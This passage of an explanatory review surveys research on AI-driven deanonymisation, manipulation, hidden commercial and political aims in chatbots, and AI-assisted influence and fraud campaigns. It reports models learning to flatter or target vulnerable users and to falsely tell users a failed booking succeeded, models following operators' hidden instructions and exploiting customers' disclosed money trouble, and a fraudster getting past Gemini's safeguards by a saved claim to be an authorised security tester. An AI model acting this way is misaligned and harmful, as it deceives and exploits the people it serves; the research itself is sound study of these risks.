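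The result depended heavily on how much a person had written. Fable identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. It identified 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. A Reddit username is not a legal name, and Reddit already displays it next to the comment, but the test shows that some people's writing is recognisable enough to connect them with anonymous posts they have made elsewhere.

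Fable also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published who wrote which review, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Its mistakes would not hinder an attacker much, because its stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and an attacker could discard the low-confidence answers. On recent public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or higher for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

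Web search lets models identify people they do not already know. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around the public details of real people and removed direct identifiers such as their names. The five best systems identified 47 to 48% of the interviewees. Six of the systems with web search were right in 89 to 97% of the answers they gave with high confidence. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews where at least one system had identified the interviewee. At least one system still identified the interviewee in 85% of that sample.

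However, those interviewees came from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves publicly and invite questions, and all of them had linked to web pages about themselves. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and released, and could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, because nobody outside the company has the correct answers, but the gap suggests that the artificial test depends heavily on choosing people with a public profile.

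The same bias affects *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' system identified 67% of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and 90% of the names it gave were right. All of these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, though the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. They acknowledge that users who post such links are much easier to identify than most people who use pseudonyms.

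Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues as the models, but that the models are much cheaper. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. By Herley's condition, a $4 search pays for itself on a $2,000 fraud if one search in 500 leads to a victim. For Runner's $45 charms, about one search in eleven would have to lead to a sale, even if everything else were free. Looking people up by name therefore suits blackmail and large frauds better than small ones. It also works best on people who write a lot in public, and many of Runner's customers probably did not.

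### Models that find vulnerable users unprompted

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users even when nobody has asked it to. They trained a small Llama model to get a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on customer ratings in much the same way, because the ratings are free and satisfied customers come back.

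In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers designed some users to reward encouragement and others to reward sound advice. The users' background text hinted that the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the second group made up their own minds. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

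This kind of manipulation is hard to notice, because an inspector who poses as an ordinary customer sees a well-behaved chatbot. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes then manipulated people in subtler ways.

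These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers had planted the hints about who was gullible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such hints. They trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, up to half of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed the model 1,000 real posts in which Reddit users described a conflict and asked whether they were to blame, and judged its answers against the forum's verdicts.

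When the model could not tell who wanted validation, training made it more likely to take everyone's side. Before training, it sided with about 34% of the people whom the forum had blamed. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the proportion of training users who wanted validation. It rose almost as much among people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among people who made no request (13 points). When users' wishes were stated during training, however, the model behaved much as in the study by Williams and colleagues. It took the side of people who asked for validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others.

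Training on approval therefore seems to make a model target particular users when it can tell users apart, and flatter users in general when it can't. In Zhang's simulations, the opening message was a poor predictor of what a user wanted. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more information about each user, and the experiments on trait inference suggest that it could use that information. Real products may be closer to the conditions that produced targeting, but neither team tested its models on real users.

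### What tailoring adds to a good message

Once an operator has chosen someone, they can also use data about that person to tailor the message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on whether tailoring works as mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or no gains in others.

Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit readers' personalities, and across four studies these worked better than unpersonalised messages. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found the same for political advertisements, though the effects were small. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people online, sometimes giving it information such as their age, education and politics. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with this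 information had an "81.7% higher chance" than a human opponent of increasing someone's agreement.

That last figure is an increase in odds, so it sounds larger than it is. If two debaters are equally good, the odds that a given one does better are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. Raising those odds by 81.7% makes them about 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance. The figure also comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal information to a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without that information.

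Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) compared tailored and untailored political messages written by GPT-4. The untailored messages moved readers by 6.2 points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In the large *Science* study of conversational persuasion, using personal information added less than half a point. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found more support for tailoring, although they are sometimes grouped with the sceptics. They used machine learning to choose which of several existing advertisements to show to whom, and in their first study this beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But most of the advantage came from one of the two issues, and using more than one fact about a person brought no further gain.

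The findings conflict partly because researchers mean different things by tailoring, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. It can mean matching a message to a reader's personality or choosing an argument to suit their politics. The studies also measure different outcomes. Matz's and Simchon's participants mostly judged how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Tappin measured people's opinions after they had seen one.

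In their own experiment, Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a topic with GPT-5, which they had instructed to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against a motion. People found the AI more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality made little difference, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent. An AI that agrees with someone has little to persuade them of, so a high rating for persuasiveness does not mean that it changed their mind.

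The quality of the untailored message also matters, because tailoring can improve a strong advertisement much less than a weak one. In a conversation, even a model that knows nothing about the other person can respond to their objections, so some tailoring happens anyway. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people had no clear preference between AI and human advertisements written for their personality type, choosing the AI's 51% of the time. When both used general appeals such as authority or popularity, people chose the AI's 59% of the time. The study did not compare tailored with untailored advertisements, so it cannot settle the dispute, but the AI's advantage in this study did not come from tailoring.

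Matching a good message to someone's personality or background probably adds a few points at best. Choosing the right person can matter far more. In the invented example above, a fairly crude filter made the average lead 48 times as likely to pay. Two kinds of tailoring may have larger effects. Eder's results suggest that an AI that echoes someone's opinions can win their trust before it asks for anything. And a fraudster who knows the name of someone's bank or grandchild can use it to make a lie believable. The experiments above tested tailored arguments and advertisements, not false claims about who was writing.

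### Products whose flaws show slowly

A platform that sells many products can also use data to choose what to offer. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar model a platform that repeatedly offers a customer one of several products. The customer learns which ones are good only from experience. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are and their flaws take time to show. The platform has data from many earlier customers, so it can tell in advance which products are glossy.

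A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the platform can profit from this. Suppose that half of all products are flawed, and that a flaw in an ordinary product has a 50% chance of showing in any month. A flawed product then has a one-in-eight chance of getting through three months without trouble, while a good one always does. After three trouble-free months, a sensible customer can calculate the chance that the product is good:

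0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125) = 0.89

But if the product's gloss would hide any flaw for a year, three good months are no evidence of quality, and the chance that the product is good is still 50%. The platform knows this and the customer does not, so the platform can charge the price of a product that is 89% likely to be good. The gloss also keeps the customer paying for longer. A flaw in an ordinary product shows after two months on average, but one hidden for the first year would show after fourteen.

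In the economists' model, the platform's knowledge helps customers if a product's gloss wears off quickly, because the platform then earns more by directing them to good products. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering bad products that look good, and customers end up worse off than if it had known less about them. A larger range of products makes this worse because the platform has more low-quality, glossy products to choose from.

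The platform in this model only has to know more than its customers about when they will become disappointed. It does not have to lie or find unusually gullible people. The result depends on customers failing to allow for the platform's greater knowledge. If they understood it, they would be suspicious of the platform's recommendations, and a few good months would reassure them less. The model does not show how often real platforms behave this way. To find out, researchers would need to compare what a platform recommended with what it already knew about later complaints, and the platform holds both sets of records.

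## AI assistants that serve a hidden aim

The platform in the economists' model profits only from choosing what to offer. An assistant that talks to the customer can also argue for the offer, answer objections and leave out the drawbacks. Customers may think such an assistant is an impartial adviser, although the company that runs it writes its instructions and may gain from their decisions.

### How an operator plants an aim

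The easiest way to give an assistant a hidden aim is to write it in the *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the operator that the model receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. Developers train models to prioritise these instructions over the user's requests. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a hidden aim, the model recommended the refund all twenty times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

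An operator can also train the aim into an assistant by rewarding replies that lead to a sale or a changed opinion. The persuasion researchers did something similar when they trained a second model to pick whichever reply would shift opinions most. Training takes more work than writing a system prompt, but it leaves no written instruction that could leak.

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and whoever controls the collection can also slant the answers by filling it with misleading material. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment that combined such material with instructions for the assistant to reframe whatever it found. The accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points, and that of AI agents deciding on people's behalf fell by up to 28. The task was artificial, and because the experiment combined the two methods, it is unclear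 how much effect the misleading material would have had alone.

An assistant can serve a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent battery and a poor screen. If the assistant asks only how long the battery must last, it can use a shopper's truthful answer to justify recommending that laptop, even if the shopper cares more about the screen. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test of this method on simulated shoppers. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did.

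There is little public evidence that large AI companies use any of these methods to sell things. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the major documented advertising products, from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, label their advertisements and keep them separate from the chatbot's answer. Smaller operators are harder to observe, because outsiders can read their chatbots' replies but not the instructions the chatbots were given. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that run chatbots supplied by other companies.

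The best-known political case is from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started making claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. This was clumsy, because users could easily notice claims that had nothing to do with their questions. A more careful operator would tell the chatbot to make such claims only when a related subject came up.

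### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built a chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks the chatbot behaved normally, so that people could get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks.

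For 1,422 of the participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do so only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and only once per conversation, in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of those groups, with 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

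The topic should have made persuasion fairly easy. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and everyday conversations often touch on money and work.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side it argued, while one conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. Support for a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 points with open persuasion. The hidden effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the three survey questions combined, and was not distinguishable from zero on the $1,500 proposal alone.

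The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. People in the hidden-persuasion group held about 65 conversations each, and the subject came up in 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

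To estimate the effect on those who did hear the argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the share of people whom the instruction had exposed to it:

effect on those exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The share is 51% rather than 60% because it includes only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, minus any similar conversations in the other groups. The calculation also assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument. The researchers' more exact figure is 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

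Rare openings therefore explain only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Much of the rest may be due to brevity, since the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded by the time people were surveyed. About a quarter of them had had a suitable conversation in the previous 24 hours, and the estimated effect on those exposed in this group was 0.14 SD. However, this group chose different topics from the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

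Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they did not change their minds more than the third with the fewest did.

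Velez and colleagues point out several reasons why a determined company might be more persuasive. They deliberately kept the instruction mild, did not train the models to be more persuasive and did not supply biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and they knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. However, persuasion was probably easier than it would be in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and prompted them to discuss economics. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue. They also note that a shift this small could matter in a close election.

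### What users noticed

Even this restrained persuasion slightly changed how people rated the chatbot. On five-point scales, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it. These small differences in average ratings don't mean that many people worked out what the chatbot was doing.

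People in the group did not trust the chatbot measurably less or send it fewer messages. But the researchers paid them to use it, so this is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave. The impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade rose by 1.55 SD with the open persuader, compared with 0.13 SD with the hidden instruction.

An operator who wants a larger effect could tell the chatbot to raise the subject more often or argue harder, but either change would make the aim easier to notice. A company that depends on people using its assistant every day has much more to lose from being noticed than a seller who expects to deal with each customer only once.

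### When the user brings a decision

Hidden aims have had much larger effects in experiments where people ask for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people whose chatbot argued for the sponsored books. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, the rate was 26.8%, which was not reliably different from search, so the increase came from the arguments rather than the chat format.

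Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected the promotion. But the chatbot seems to have had more effect on which book people wanted than on whether they wanted one. Participants could exchange their book for cash, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept it, with no reliable difference between the search page and the chatbots.

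A sponsored book may be just as good as any other, so these readers may have lost nothing. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a provably worse option. Participants set up a virtual savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. Each provider charged a commission on every purchase and a percentage of the final value. If someone puts in an amount x each period, the commission is β and the final percentage is α, the payout is proportional to:

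(x − β) × (1 − α)

Suppose provider A charges a hypothetical $2 per purchase and 10% at the end, while provider B charges $10 and 4%. For someone who puts in $100 each time, A leaves 98 × 0.90 = $88.20 and B leaves 90 × 0.96 = $86.40. At $200, B leaves more, $182.40 against $178.20. Market gains and losses change both figures by the same proportion, so for almost any amount one provider pays more whatever the market does. Choosing the other is therefore a mistake that a taste for risk cannot explain.

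When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the worse provider, the share of people who chose the better one fell by 29.3 percentage points compared with no advice. When it promoted the better provider, the share rose by 23.6 points. The effects were just as large when the researchers told people that their bank supplied the chatbot and had a financial interest in their choice. Ordinary participants acting as paid advisers could also steer people to the worse provider, but the bank's chatbot lowered the share of good choices by 13.6 points more than they did. Professional financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbot.

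So people seem to make little use of a warning that an adviser has a commercial interest. A more specific warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment on political persuasion in which some participants saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Seeing them made the chatbot less persuasive. This warning may have worked better than the commercial ones because it was more detailed, but people may also be warier of a chatbot with political aims than of one that is selling something.

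In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people ready-made problems about purchases or their personal lives, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful tracker might not exist, another was over budget because of unnecessary features, and the third had a subscription that became expensive over time. Participants discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. In two of the three groups, GPT-4o secretly had one of the harmful options as a target and earned points for steering people towards it.

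Participants whose adviser had a hidden aim had 5.2 to 8.0 times the odds of rating the target above the good option, depending on the group and the type of problem. If 20% of people would have done so anyway, the hidden aim would raise that share to between 57% and 67%. In one of the two groups with manipulative advisers, GPT-4o was also given a list of psychological tactics, but this did not make it clearly more effective overall. According to Jiang and colleagues, participants still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. The researchers call their findings preliminary because participants did not have to buy a tracker or face the consequences of the advice.

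### Which models comply, and whom they press

These experiments with people used only a few models. Jiang and colleagues tested fifteen, using 540 written scenarios in which a customer asks a company's assistant to help choose between two options. They first asked each model the question repeatedly with no hidden aim. They then set the operator's goal to be the option the model had not recommended, so that they could attribute a rise in recommendations for that option to the instruction.

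Fourteen of the fifteen models promoted the operator's choice. Among the nine freely available models, the share of replies promoting it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with a plain goal. It reached 62.5% when the instructions added that managers and lawyers had approved the goal, and 69.3% when they instead offered points for success and told the model to consider what the customer wanted and feared. Three Gemini models followed a plain goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions.

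The researchers also tested whether models use what customers reveal about themselves. Each message came in two versions that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." A reply counted as exploitative if it used that sentence as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option. The measure of targeting compares how much the goal raised the exploitation rate in each version:

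targeting = rise among vulnerable customers − rise among the others

In an invented example, the goal raises the rate from 2% to 20% among customers short of money and from 1% to 9% among the others. Targeting is then 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. The actual figures for the nine freely available models were 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and the models used a customer's ignorance slightly less than another customer's claim to be knowledgeable. Twelve of the fifteen models used distress or money trouble to support the operator's goal.

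Patrice Runner had to rent mailing lists to find people with low incomes. A customer who confides in an assistant volunteers that information, and most of these tests did not instruct the model to look for weaknesses. But all the customers were fictional, and the study measured what models wrote, so it cannot show how many real customers would have taken the voucher.

### Manipulative tactics often add little

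Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether an assistant that uses more manipulative tactics gets better results. They used Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal concerning a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. They gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or make things up. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

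In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. The two versions did equally well on most measures of belief and behaviour, but the first did better on a few, such as changing people's minds about a supplement. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the model's favour, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

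The subject mattered more. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments, where it also made people more likely to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. It was least effective on supplements. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model less persuasive on health, but the health cards, which contained supposed customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

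In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) likewise found that manipulative language is a poor guide to how much people's beliefs change. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, careers and investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, for instance to make people depend on it or believe that risky investments are generally a good idea. The hidden aim doubled the odds that someone's belief would shift in the harmful direction. Scores from existing methods for detecting particular manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to how far beliefs moved. An overall rating of persuasiveness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14.

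Shen and colleagues measured beliefs right after the conversation, so the effects could fade with time. They also avoided high-stakes subjects, so a harmful aim could have larger effects than they found. Their study and the one by Sabour's team suggest that an operator needs little knowledge of psychology. A goal and a capable model are often sufficient, and an assistant can serve the goal through ordinary, reasonable-sounding advice.

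### Adapting to the user's body

An operator can also conceal what the assistant knows about the user. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

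Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had the signals and 26% when it didn't. One participant who had learned about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

The effect is large, but the evidence is weak because the sample was tiny, each person discussed a different topic in every conversation, and the signals always came together with the instruction to adapt. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have made it more persuasive whether or not it read people's emotions correctly. A larger experiment could give the model someone else's heart rate. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, the measurements would not explain the effect.

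### Why a shopper may be easier to steer than a voter

The effects of a hidden aim range from almost none to influencing most choices. This may be because an assistant has to wait for a chance to covertly persuade someone about politics, whereas shoppers and investors give it one by asking for advice. The table compares the results that can be expressed in percentage points, but only their rough sizes are comparable because the outcomes differ.

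| Experiment | How the subject came up | What changed | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, hidden instruction | The chatbot mentioned it when a conversation allowed | Support for a $1,500 basic income | 1 |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | The researchers assigned it | Support for a $1,500 basic income | 21 |
| Greubel and colleagues | Participants had to choose a provider | Choice of the worse provider | 29 |
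| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Participants had to choose a book | Choice of a sponsored book | 39 |

The open conversation about basic income had an effect much closer to the effects in the shopping and investment experiments than to the effect of the hidden instruction. This suggests that politics itself is not the main obstacle. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test on their own platform, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some people, the chatbot had an instruction to present social media favourably. It shifted their views by 0.168 SD, more than twice the estimate for people who heard the hidden argument about basic income, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

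Assistants do seem to get few chances to influence users on politics. On the same platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. By contrast, everyone who asks an airline's assistant about a refund is making a decision in which the airline has a stake.

However, the number of openings cannot be the whole explanation, because people who heard the argument about basic income still shifted their views very little, and those who heard it more often shifted no further. A shopper's request may matter more because it lets the chatbot argue at length than because it provides an opening. Someone who asks which fund to buy expects the whole conversation to be about funds, and usually decides soon after it ends. A chatbot that inserts two sentences about basic income into a conversation about a household budget cannot go on for long without revealing its aim, and its effect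 has to last until the survey or the election.

There are at least two rival explanations. One is that most people in the basic-income experiment already had a view, which the chatbot argued against, while few people have a prior opinion about two unfamiliar funds. The other is that the shopping and investment experiments were short, paid sessions with small stakes, whereas Velez and colleagues followed people through weeks of ordinary use. If the second explanation is right, hidden commercial aims would also have much weaker effects outside the laboratory.

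An experiment with real customers could separate these explanations. A shop could randomly give its assistant a hidden preference for some products and record what people buy with their own money over several weeks. One explanation is that customers are easy to steer when they ask for advice, because asking gives the assistant a chance to recommend something. That would be wrong if the purchases of customers who asked shifted by only about one percentage point. It would also be in doubt if an assistant could sell just as well through passing remarks in unrelated conversations.

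The political counterpart would be a test that gives a chatbot a hidden preference and includes only people who ask it how to vote. If the chatbot moved them no more than the passing remarks about basic income did, then being asked for advice would not be enough to let a chatbot sway people. Such a test would need a very large number of users, because only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

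## Political influence outside the laboratory

Few political operators run an assistant that people already consult every day. The persuasion experiments supplied an audience, but most operators have to find their own among people who have not agreed to listen, are not paid and can leave whenever they like.

### How an automated campaign works

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that catch people misusing their products. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably Chinese, whose staff used ChatGPT. They invented Americans from various backgrounds and asked ChatGPT to write batches of short, colloquial comments in their voices. One campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. The other attacked American tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed Donald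 Trump but never Xi Jinping. Fake accounts on X then posted the results.

The accounts also have to look like independent people who happen to agree. One team used ChatGPT to polish a work report that recommended giving each account a believable daily life, having accounts respond to each other's posts, and keeping spare accounts in case the platform closed some. The team also asked for code to log in and manage interactions across several platforms automatically.

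A language model can do much of the writing and translation, but it cannot give a new account followers. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, a summary of OpenAI's February 2026 report, gives an example from a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet. Different accounts posted tweets generated from a single prompt. One tweet passed 150,000 views and another got hardly any, which roughly matched how many people each account already reached.

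### The forecast of AI swarms

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argued in *Science* that such campaigns could soon run with very little human work or supervision. Their article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describes groups of AI agents that would have lasting identities and memories, work across several platforms, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write and adapting to people's reactions.

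The main danger they foresee is false consensus. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by how many others seem to believe it, so a thousand apparently independent voices could influence someone whom no single argument would convince. A swarm could also fill the web with material that future language models learn from.

This is a forecast, and the article does not measure a working swarm's effect on an election. The individual abilities exist, but the documented campaigns still rely heavily on people. The largest one in OpenAI's February report was discovered through a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports described hundreds of staff running thousands of fake accounts. A swarm could do the same work with far fewer employees, and so fewer potential witnesses. It might also persuade more people, but that depends on whether anyone reads what the accounts post.

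### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, so there is a public record of which comments persuaded someone.

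The researchers compared three kinds of comment. A model wrote the first kind using only the post it was answering. For the second, it also used guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the team's draft results, the three kinds earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time respectively, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. Personal information made almost no difference, as in most of the experiments on tailoring.

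Linch puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier test, OpenAI paid people to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and those arguments reached only about the 78th percentile. One possible reason for the difference is that the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. An invented personal history gives a comment more authority than an honest stranger's argument has, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the lies from that of the arguments.

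Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The forum's moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same question without experimenting on unwitting people. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish.

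Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks its deception made it more realistic, since real manipulators will also lie. The study was less realistic about how much attention people pay, because those who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to argue with them and expect to read the replies. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory when they have come for an argument, but hardly any campaign can count on such an audience.

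### "American Patriot"

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reconstructs the operation behind a Telegram channel called "American Patriot" from files that the security company found in May 2026. A Russian speaker working alone had posed as a patriotic American veteran for five years and built an audience of about 17,000 subscribers. He started the channel in February 2021, when Facebook and Twitter were removing followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and many of them were moving to Telegram. For the first two years he mostly forwarded posts promoting dubious cryptocurrencies, and after that he shared news links with QAnon catchphrases.

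In September 2025 he began to automate the channel, first with AI-made images and later with posts written entirely by Google's Gemini. His scripts sent Gemini a news story with instructions to find a "hidden angle" and write in the voice of the patriot. Gemini presented a report on American talks with Iran as a sign that "the control matrix is collapsing". He could approve each post himself or let the scripts publish without him. Posts appeared every twenty minutes throughout the first night, and Russian slang slipped into the English. He complained to Gemini, which wrote a timetable with no posts between 3 and 6 a.m. US Eastern time.

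Gemini's safeguards did not stop him, because he had claimed to be an authorised security tester and the program saved that claim to a file it reloaded every session. Gemini also helped him set up servers and guess passwords. He used 73 access keys, probably stolen, so the AI cost him almost nothing.

He wanted money from his subscribers, whom he called "mammoths", Russian slang for easy victims. He offered them a cryptocurrency wallet with a bonus worth about $380, but the download was a remote-control program that gave him access to their computers. Anyone who entered the recovery phrase of an existing wallet also gave him control of that wallet. He later promoted his own digital token and asked Gemini how much he could earn from 5,000 active users by talking up its price and then selling. A chatbot, presented as part of a secret military financial network, gave users higher ranks for recruiting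 others.

His known gains were small. He emptied at least one person's wallet, broke into at least one company and cracked the administrator passwords of 29 websites. The token earned little, and the chatbot was not working when Trend Micro examined it. Not all of the audience can be attributed to AI, because he had run the channel for more than four years before he automated it.

About 6% of the channel's messages mentioned Russia, Ukraine or related subjects, but Trend Micro found none that argued for Russian interests. The channel used politics to attract potential victims and gain their trust. The political content may also have been the kind of filter Cormac Herley described, because people who find QAnon absurd would not have subscribed. Using Gemini, one man could do the work of several employees, but he still needed subscribers who would install his software.

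### Which operations found an audience

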